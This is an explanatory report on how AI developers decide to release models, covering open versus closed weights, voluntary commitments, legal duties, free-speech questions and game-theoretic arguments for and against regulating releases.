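# Voluntary and legally imposed norms for releasing AI models, and the record of voluntary commitments

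## What is a release norm, and what makes it voluntary?

A release norm is a shared expectation about when AI developers make a trained model available to outsiders, to whom and in what form, and what they publish about it. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a paper by eighteen experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, observed that a fairly small number of for-profit companies had made most decisions about releasing the most capable models, largely in private. Governments have since become more involved. Some people want the law to restrict the release of dangerous models, others want it to make developers more open, and others would leave both matters to the developers.

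### Weights and the range of release options

A trained model is essentially a very long list of numbers. These numbers, called weights, hold what the model learned in training, and a computer combines them with a user's input to produce an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the finished weights can run the model without spending that money or involving the developer. They can also alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, fine-tuning takes little money or effort and can remove the developer's safeguards.

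Developers have several options between keeping a model's weights secret and giving them to everyone. Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, ranked six levels of release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), based on systems announced between 2018 and 2022. From least to most open, the levels are fully closed, staged release, hosted access through an app or website, access through an API (an interface through which other people's software sends requests to the model), downloadable weights, and fully open. More open release lets outside researchers study the model more thoroughly but gives the developer less control over misuse. At the closed end, a few rich organisations keep the power to decide how the technology works and whom it serves.

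Grouped by what outsiders receive, the options come to five.

| Option | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, or at most an announcement or a paper | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Selected partners | Use of the model, for those the developer approves | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Structured access | Use through an app or API that the developer controls | Midjourney's image generator, Anthropic's Claude 4 |
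| Open weights | A copy of the model to run and modify | DeepSeek R1, Meta's Llama 4 |
| Full publication | The weights together with training code and data | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Staged release is not in the table because it means moving through these options over time rather than choosing one. OpenAI staged the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms.

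Structured access keeps the weights on machines that the developer or its contractors run. This lets the developer enforce rules on users and put safety filters between them and the model, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). A developer can also release one model in two ways. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users. Organisations with a legitimate purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos.

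The boundaries between release categories are not always clear. Solaiman counts BLOOM, a language model that over 1,000 volunteer researchers built in public, as fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places it one step below that because its licence restricts some uses. Companies often call a model "open source" when they have published only the weights, although the software community's long-standing definition also requires a licence that permits nearly any use.

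Not everyone can use a model that is free to download. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from practical access to it. It puts the price of the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, at $200,000 or more at the start of 2025. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of training, but far more than most individuals can afford. Smaller models derived from DeepSeek R1 could run on a personal computer.

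### Why publishing weights is final

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted them a few hours later because the team had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the files and reposted them on GitHub and Hugging Face. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, the model can now never be removed from the internet.

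A developer in Microsoft's position can ask hosting sites to take copies down, which deters many casual users, but people with copies on private machines can still share them directly with one another. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the inability to rescind access among the distinctive properties of open models, along with weak monitoring, because a developer does not normally see what people do with a model that runs on their own computers. The operator of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it. Licence terms still apply after publication but are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

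A hosted service leaves the developer with far more control. The developer can check who its users are, limit how much they use the model, block any of them at any time, or turn the model off. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had no quick way to comply except by disabling both models for all customers. Hundreds of millions of people had access to the service. Fable was back online by 1 July.

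This difference determines when a rule about release can work. A regulator who discovers a danger in a hosted model can still order its withdrawal. Such an order can achieve very little once the weights are public, so a rule meant to limit access must apply before publication. A developer that keeps a model closed can also release it later (GPT-2 is now a free download), but it cannot undo an open release. Waiting has downsides too, however, and being irreversible does not by itself make publication a mistake. Bateman and colleagues found no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model that, in hindsight, it clearly should have withheld. They called that judgement tentative, and it dates from July 2024, before the much more capable models of the past two years.

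Hosting a model does not guarantee that its weights stay private. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Restricting downloads to approved people protects the weights even less, because any recipient can pass the files on. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA model in March 2023 but could not keep the files within the approved group.

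### Access and disclosure

The word "open" covers both access and disclosure, which a developer can grant separately. Access is whether outsiders can use, copy or alter the model. Disclosure is what the developer tells the public about the model's training data, capabilities, testing, safeguards and failures. Solaiman similarly distinguishes the model itself from the documents and data that help outsiders analyse its risks or build a copy.

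Researchers can run their own tests on a model if they have its weights, but the weights do not reveal where the training data came from, who labelled it and on what terms, or how much energy the training used. Nor do they show who uses the model after release and what harm follows. A developer can therefore release a model's weights and disclose little else about it. Özcan and colleagues note that when Meta released its Llama 4 models with open weights in 2025, it published no assessment of them against its own safety framework, the document in which a developer states which capabilities call for which safeguards. A company can also keep its weights secret and still publish a long system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

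Releasing a model's weights and disclosing information about it have tended to go together. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 transparency index in which the developers of major open models were generally more forthcoming than their closed rivals. But a norm can demand either one without the other. Publishing weights gives others the model's capabilities, while a system card can report a dangerous capability without providing it. Some disclosures, however, such as training code and detailed settings, help others build a similar model. Developers withhold these partly for fear of misuse and partly to protect themselves from competitors.

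### From a developer's own policy to a legal duty

In this report, a norm is voluntary if no law requires it and breaking it does not in itself carry a legal penalty. There are several steps between a company's private resolution and a statute, and at each step someone new gains a say in what the developer does.

One kind of voluntary norm is a developer's own policy. In its Frontier AI Framework, for example, Meta says it will not release a model it rates as high risk and will stop developing one it rates as critical. Meta wrote those rules, applies them and can rewrite them. A community norm is less formal, since nobody signs it, but it covers more developers. Most leading developers, for example, now publish a system card with a new model because customers, researchers and journalists expect one.

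In an industry code, companies make the same promise together. Seventeen Chinese AI companies did this in December 2024, when the AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated a set of safety pledges. Companies can also make commitments to governments. Several American companies made commitments to the White House in 2023, and 16 developers made similar ones at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. A government can shame a company that breaks such a promise, but the promise alone doesn't give it the power to impose a fine.

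A law-backed code offers companies one way to meet an existing legal duty. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, does this for duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is optional, but companies that decline are still bound by the Act. The least voluntary norm is a plain legal duty, such as the requirement in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, that large developers be transparent about their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

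A single norm can move through several of these steps. Safety frameworks began in 2023 as documents that a few companies chose to write. The Seoul signatories turned them into a promise to governments, and California then brought them under a statute. Each move changes who can complain about a breach and what the complaint can lead to, but it may do less to help anyone detect a breach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because little information is public and no standard audit exists.

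### Restraint, openness and pressure

Governments can use the law to promote the release of AI models as well as to restrict it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, has set out options for a government worried about powerful open-weight models. The restrictive measures in NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* include a ban on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and compulsory staged release. The agency also considers promoting open weights through subsidies, purchasing rules and favourable regulation. Its middle option is monitoring, which would require companies to give the government information but leave them free to publish.

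Existing law already includes both restrictions on release and measures that favor openness. The June 2026 order against Anthropic required the company to restrict access. SB 53 requires disclosure, and the EU's AI Act somewhat rewards open release by exempting open models from some of its obligations. A legislature could combine these aims, for instance by requiring a developer to publish a model's test results and keep its weights private.

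The distinction between voluntary and imposed norms can also be unclear when no statute applies. Bateman and colleagues use the phrase "the shadow of the law" to describe how lawsuits, draft bills and the prospect of regulation had affected release decisions before any legislature passed a rule on them. A developer may restrain itself because it expects lawsuits or stricter regulation if it does not.

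The pressure was more direct in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic made commitments while its best products were off the market by government order. The US Commerce Department lifted its controls on the company's two models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from the Commerce Secretary saying that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet those commitments. Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, which *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) presents as an attempt to avoid similar delays. Anthropic may well have thought some of these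 promises sensible, since it had already said in its June statement that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process.

OpenAI's case is harder to classify. In late June the White House asked the company to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed but said it did not prefer to release models this way. President Trump had signed an executive order that month under which developers may offer the government early access to their most capable models, and the order was expressly voluntary. When the limits on GPT-5.6 ended in July, a White House official denied that the administration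 had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company had never needed permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But OpenAI had received the request within two weeks of the order that took its main rival's models offline.

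## Why leave release decisions to developers?

People who want developers to keep control over release do not all trust developers. Some think a company understands its own model better than any regulator could. Others worry more about governments or a few large companies, and want capable models to spread too widely for either to control. Most of their arguments are about laws that would restrict the publication of weights, and are much weaker against a law that only requires a company to publish its test results.

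### Knowledge and speed

A developer knows its model from training and testing it, and can also see how people use it if it hosts the model. A legislature starts without that knowledge and can take years to act. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) call government approval before release a sound policy, but they warn that agency procedure may be too slow for AI. An American regulator would need new powers from Congress and would then have to write its rules through a formal process. A company can change its release policy as soon as it finds something worrying in a test.

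The United States has favoured self-regulation for new technology before. NTIA cites the Clinton administration's 1997 internet policy, under which governments were to "encourage industry self-regulation wherever appropriate". Londono (2026) took a similar view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcoming a voluntary accord between the White House and leading AI companies as a path toward a self-regulation standard.

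But a developer that knows how its model did in tests may not know what millions of people will do with it. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* that no organisation can foresee all the risks of a model that others will adapt to new purposes. They also pointed out that a developer's commitments may change. A company can loosen its policy as quickly as it can tighten it, perhaps because a rival is about to launch.

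Defenders of voluntary norms can answer the first point by noting that developers can bring in outside testers without a law requiring it. The second point is harder to answer. The slowness of legislation is mainly a problem for statutes that spell out technical details. Congress could instead set a general duty and let an agency or the developers update the specifics.

### Norms that researchers build together

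Liang and Bommasani, both at Stanford University, wanted the research community to work out release norms collectively. In May 2022 developers' policies differed widely. Meta and EleutherAI favoured broad release, OpenAI offered the public only an API, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. Liang and colleagues thought developers shouldn't each decide alone, because one reckless release could harm everyone, and companies that didn't share lessons would each rediscover the same harms, with society suffering each time.

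Their proposal divides a release decision into four questions for the developer. The first is what to release, which could be a paper, code, data, API access or weights. The second is who gets it, starting with trusted colleagues, then approved applicants, then the public. The third is when to widen access, which should depend on safety tests and on whether enough time has passed to study the results. The fourth is how to look after the release, including how users can report faults.

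A review board would apply these questions to real cases. A developer would announce that a model was available for study and list its most needed research. A researcher would submit a two- or three-page proposal stating the aims, the access required and a plan for managing ethical and security risks. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, would review the proposal, and the board would recommend approval, rejection or delay. The developer would make the final decision and provide any access it approved. Norms would develop from these decisions over time, much as case law does.

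The board would have had no power to overrule a developer, and would have covered only research access, not product launches. Its designers argued that everyone would see when a developer went against a recommendation, and that discussion would sometimes change the developer's mind. They also hoped companies would welcome sharing responsibility with a trusted body.

The board appears never to have operated. A year later the field still had no standards body, and no organization regularly convened discussions about release. In February 2024 Kapoor, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that developers and users of open-weight models still lacked established norms about which of them is responsible for safety. Neither Liang nor Bommasani took this as a reason for legal limits. In a policy brief, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues urged policymakers to be cautious and to consult developers of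 open models before acting.

Informal norms have done better than the formal board. At a workshop run by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), one speaker said the open-source community had often done a good job of "public enforcement" against risky practices. Such enforcement can embarrass developers, but it cannot stop one that doesn't care about its reputation.

### The burden of proof and marginal risk

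The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people can already cause with existing tools. If a model gives instructions that anyone can find through a search engine, withholding it may achieve little. A release can also be compared with a closed version of the same model, but that comparison has to account for users sometimes getting around a hosted model's safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a six-step framework and tried it on two kinds of misuse: automated searches for software flaws that attackers can exploit, and fake sexual imagery of real people.

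| Step | Software flaws | Fake sexual imagery |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources? | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Measure the existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated search tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping software |
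| 3. Examine existing defences | Defenders use the same tools and pay for bug reports | Platforms take down known images, but the software is widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Adapted models let non-experts depict specific people, and have harmed real victims |
| 5. Ask how easily society could defend itself | AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws | Many image models run on a phone, so containing them is not feasible |
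| 6. State assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders keep better tools, and better models do not upset the balance | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the same steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. They said that none of the six could therefore show on its own that open models had made society less safe, though being incomplete did not make the studies wrong. They also cited two studies on biological weapons in which a language model was not significantly better than the internet as a source of the information needed for an attack.

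An unproven risk may still be large, however, and a government that waits for proof may get it only after the weights are public. The paper's framework does not cover unforeseen dangers, and the paper leaves out AI takeover scenarios. The framework also offers no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks. The paper's low rating of the risk from software flaws is nearly three years old and depends on the assumption that better models will not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Models have improved greatly since then, so the rating is weak evidence about a release today, though the method is less dated.

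The US agency NTIA studied open-weight models on President Biden's orders. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, published in July 2024, advised against restricting them "at this time". According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency looked at the risks specific to open weights rather than those of AI in general. NTIA concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

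NTIA also expected restrictions to make models harder for outsiders to examine, slow safety research, and perhaps drive talent and investment abroad. A badly drawn rule could fail to cover harmful models. The government's definition of a powerful "dual-use" model started at 10 billion parameters (roughly, weights), yet people were making child sexual abuse imagery with much smaller models.

Instead, NTIA (2024) proposed that the government collect evidence about particular risks, decide in advance which warning signs would justify a change of policy, and act on what it found, by restricting access if necessary. This would give officials time to hire experts. So although NTIA argued against restriction, it still allowed for some legal duties, and it acknowledged that the reporting duties involved could burden small companies and expose trade secrets.

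Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, proposed in *Responsibility follows control*, a post from the summer of 2026, a demanding test for when a government may block a release. The government should have clear evidence both that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had yet met the first condition, but he thought one eventually would.

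### Concentration of power

Many defenders of open weights worry less about misuse than about a few companies running the most capable AI and renting it to everyone else. In comments to NTIA, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group, warned that a handful of companies could come to decide "what knowledge and expression is allowed". It also argued that limits on open models would hurt small firms most, because they often build on free models when they can't afford to train their own. Buytaert adds that a rule that only the largest labs can afford to comply with may protect them from competitors without making anyone safer.

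Openness has a mixed record of spreading power, as some of its supporters admit. CDT notes that Google's open-source browser and phone software strengthened Google, though CDT believes Apple and Microsoft would be more dominant without that software. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power. A legislature can also exempt small developers and less capable models from its rules. That would spare most startups and universities, but not a small company that wanted to publish a model near the frontier, or the customers who would have used it.

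This argument became a public dispute in July 2026. A Chinese company had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter defending open weights (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Google and OpenAI signed that weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August and thought the worry about government limits was reasonable after what had happened to Claude Fable 5.

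Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that competition keeps AI's gains "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". It says open weights let customers control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier, and give defenders access to capabilities like those attackers use. It acknowledges that nobody can recall published weights, but says closed models are a danger too, because outsiders may not notice when they fail. Its signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

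Anthropic did not sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety concerns to protect its business. (Many signatories had commercial interests of their own, since they sell the chips or computing power used to run open models.) Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He agreed with the letter about competition and customer control.

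He disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wanted tighter controls on chips and on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). He wrote that whether open models pose more risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

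So neither side wanted a ban on open weights. The signatories also supported rigorous evaluation, but they wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Anthropic wanted the law to require tests before any harm had occurred. The letter did not address what should happen when a model fails such a test, which is the hardest question for anyone who wants developers to make the final decision on release.

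### Weights cross borders

A national law that stops companies from publishing weights at home can't stop people from downloading similar weights published elsewhere. NTIA warned that the risks would persist whatever the United States did unless other capable countries imposed similar limits. Even Amodei argued similarly against banning American businesses from using Chinese models, saying that legitimate American businesses are not the people most likely to misuse them.

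The argument is strongest when foreign open models are about as good as the ones a law would restrict. If a country's developers are well ahead, its limits can still delay the spread of the most dangerous capabilities. Amodei thinks chip controls could lengthen that delay by making it harder to train powerful models outside American jurisdiction. He accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and believes China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would suffer from them too.

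Such delays may be short, judging by Kimi K3. Amodei himself says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. That may be enough time to fix software flaws, but not to prepare for a new pathogen. In any case, American law's limited effect abroad is no reason to prefer voluntary norms. An American company's promise to hold back its weights has even less effect on a Chinese developer, since a law can at least come with trade controls or a treaty.

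### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment bars the US government from abridging freedom of speech. If publishing weights counts as speech, a law against it may be unconstitutional. The Abundance Institute, a commenter quoted by NTIA, claimed that people who want to publish weights have "a protected speech interest."

The claim that code is protected speech goes back to encryption cases of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a government licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that source code, the form of a program that humans write and read, could be protected expression. The court later withdrew that opinion and the dispute ended without a final ruling, but two other appeals courts also extended protection to code. One of them still upheld a ban on software for unlocking DVDs in 2001,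 because the law targeted what the code did rather than what it expressed.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that this reasoning fits weights poorly. Programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, but even an expert can learn almost nothing by reading a model's billions of weights, whose main purpose is to make a computer act. Rozenshtein allows that a restriction could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, but most people use hosted models and don't need the weights.

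Others base the claim on what models produce. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and design guardrails. If courts agree, the government might have trouble dictating how a model answers questions, but that alone would not give anyone the right to publish the model's weights.

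The most recent appellate ruling supports Rozenshtein's approach. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns, challenged a New Jersey law against giving them to anyone without a licence. In February 2026, the Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not "purely functional code". Courts must look at how people use the code, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. The company lost because it had not provided enough facts about its files to pass that test.

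Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when code counts as speech. The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November. The justices have not yet said whether they will hear the case. The law remains unsettled, and none of these cases concerned model weights.

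Even if courts ruled that weights are speech, some regulation would still be possible. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing system for model releases if it gives developers adequate procedural safeguards. They think classifying AI research as secret would be much harder, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

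## Why impose release rules by law?

Supporters of legal limits argue that even a careful and honest company may release a dangerous model, because other people would suffer most of the harm and waiting could let a rival take the market. A single developer's mistake can also make the weights available to everyone.

### Harm to outsiders

Companies normally have good reasons to make their products safe, because customers avoid dangerous ones, injured people sue and regulators impose fines. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued that these pressures are probably weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model, so they can't reward a company for making a safer one. Many of the people a model might harm aren't customers. The paper compares this to a brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall over 8,000 cars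 in 2018. A pedestrian hit by one of those cars would have had no say in which car the driver bought. Economists call such harm a negative externality and expect companies to spend too little on preventing it.

Lawsuits could make developers pay for some of this harm without any new rules on release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Elizabeth Seger and her co-authors, describes liability as more flexible than regulation and generally less burdensome. But victims may struggle to prove that a developer is responsible for what a criminal did with its model, and courts award damages only after the harm has happened. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, however large the catastrophe. The paper therefore treats liability as a supplement to regulation.

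But the benefits of a release also go largely to outsiders. A developer that gives away its weights collects little of what startups and researchers gain from them, so if the model is fairly harmless, the developer may well release too little. The externality argument supports restriction only when the marginal risk to outsiders exceeds what they gain.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, have finished similar models. Each can release its model now or test it for several months first. The numbers below are invented and show what each outcome is worth to the companies, not to the public.

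| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 9 |
| A releases early | A gets 9, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B waits, A gets 9 by releasing early and 6 by waiting. If B releases early, A gets 3 by doing the same and 2 by waiting. So A does better to release early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release early and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The two companies could promise each other to wait, but each would still gain by breaking the promise.

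Now suppose that a developer that breaks its promise loses goodwill worth 2. Releasing early while the rival waits still brings 7, compared with 6 if both wait, so the agreement still fails. But a developer no longer gains by copying a rival that has already released, since following would bring 1 and waiting brings 2. One company may then rush while the other holds back. If the loss were below 1, a developer would still gain by copying, and if it were below 3, a developer would still gain by releasing first.

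A legal penalty above 3 changes the result. With a penalty of 4, a developer that releases early gets 5 if its rival waits and minus 1 if its rival releases too. Waiting is now better in both cases, so both companies wait, each gets 6, and neither pays the penalty. A company could therefore sincerely ask for a law that threatens to punish it. But the threat has to be credible. A fine of 10 with a one-in-four chance of detection is an expected penalty of only 2.5, which is too low to change the result. Reputational damage above 3 would work as well as a fine, but only if outsiders noticed the breach and cared enough about it.

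The result also depends on the reward for releasing first. Askell and her co-authors acknowledge that this reward may be small in AI, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If releasing first brought 5 instead of 9, each developer would prefer to wait as long as it trusted the other to wait. Building trust might then be enough to make a law unnecessary.

Experiments give some support to the idea that competition encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an exploratory analysis of a short, simplified race found that a player's position affected how safely they played. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a related two-company game in which unsafe development earns a company more in every round, whatever its rival does. Unlike in the game above, two unsafe companies also earn more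 per round than two safe ones, and unsafe development later puts the company itself at risk.

Penalizing every risky release could also be excessive. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) presents a model in which punishing all risk-taking can leave society worse off. Society did better in the model when companies could choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement and only signatories that broke it were punished. This supports letting companies opt in, but such an agreement still relies on penalties that ordinary voluntary commitments lack.

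### Repeated releases and developers outside the law

Developers release models repeatedly, so they can punish a rival that breaks an agreement. Suppose two developers agree to wait, but both release early every time after either one does. The developer that breaks the agreement gets 9 instead of 6 in that round, then 3 instead of 6 in every later round. Neither has a reason to break the agreement if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. So two patient companies could restrain themselves without a law. That becomes much harder if one of them thinks the next release will decide who wins the market, or if neither can see what the other is doing.

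*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a richer version of this problem, in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If either firm gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels they may either race or hold back, and when it is high enough they don't race forever. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, so the result is less reassuring about dangers that would hurt the public but leave the developers in business.

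Restraint by one company may achieve little when several are racing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled three labs during a period when AI increasingly speeds up AI research. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. The 75% figure is an assumption rather than a forecast, and the model concerns the speed of research, not release.

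Gan also found that complete openness could slow the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the coordinated pace. Actual open releases are delayed and leave much out, but the result suggests that more secrecy could intensify competition even as it limits misuse.

A law that covers only some developers can leave them worse off than no law would. Suppose the penalty of 4 applies to A but not to B. A waits, B releases early, and A gets 2, which is less than the 3 it would get in an unregulated race. The public still faces one early release. As with foreign open models, this matters most when B's model is about as capable as A's, and the government must then find a way to cover B too.

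### The unilateralist's curse

Developers could release too much even if they cared only about the public good and ignored competition. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member honestly estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and some estimates are too high. Since one member is enough to take the action, the most optimistic member decides what happens. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

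Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to publish one like it has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If *N* developers decide independently, the chance that all of them judge correctly is 0.95^*N*, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^*N*. This is 5% for one developer, 23% for five and 64% for twenty, even though no developer has become less careful. The argument applies especially to open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published.

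In practice, developers' judgements are not independent. Developers read the same research and often run similar tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If they always agreed, the chance would stay at 5% however many there were. With partial agreement, the figure for twenty developers lies somewhere between 5% and 64%. A regulator that relied on the same tests would probably share the developers' blind spots.

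*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the unilateralist's curse affects only people who ignore their own fallibility. Bostrom and his co-authors themselves show that a group member can correct for it by acting only when the estimated benefit is well above zero, with a larger margin for larger groups. Developers could do this without a law, but competition gives them a reason not to.

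Others think independent action does more good than harm, as the title of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* suggests. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much progress came from people who defied their peers. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. But they suggest that people may remember such mavericks' successes better than their failures.

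Legal review makes the release of a dangerous model less likely, but it can also block a safe one. Suppose a regulator makes one decision for all twenty developers and has its own independent 5% chance of wrongly approving the dangerous model. The chance that the model is released then falls from 64% to about 3%. But if twenty developers decide for themselves, at least one will almost certainly publish a safe model, whereas one mistaken refusal by the regulator keeps it from everyone. Adding regulators increases this risk. If five agencies must all approve a release, and each independently refuses a safe model 5% of the time, together they block 23% of safe models. Officials may also lean towards refusal, because the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster than for benefits it never saw.

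The paper also considers remedies that don't require law. Developers could share their evidence before deciding, or hold a vote and respect the result. National law only partly solves the problem, because the most optimistic country can still allow releases that the others forbid.

### What supporters of legal limits propose

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that self-regulation was an important first step but unlikely to be enough for the most capable models. Testers can miss dangerous capabilities, which may appear only after users have adapted a model. Users find ways around safeguards, and models spread through publication, imitation and theft. They therefore recommended official safety standards, a duty on developers to tell regulators what they are building, and ways to enforce the standards.

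Enforcement could range from voluntary certification to an authority that names and fines offenders. For the most dangerous models, a developer might need a licence before wide release, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a drug. The paper also considered licences for development, since thieves can steal a model before its release. It warned that licensing could be too burdensome for the models of 2023 and that rushed rules could quickly become outdated.

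Seger and colleagues focused on open models and expected some future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Governments could require a risk assessment before release, set conditions for publishing weights and demand access for their own auditors, since developers might otherwise choose friendly assessors. Because users can modify published weights, testers should also be able to fine-tune the model to see how dangerous it could become.

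Some developers now also want binding rules. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the US government block or deter releases that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. This went beyond existing law and the proposals then in Congress. The rules would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

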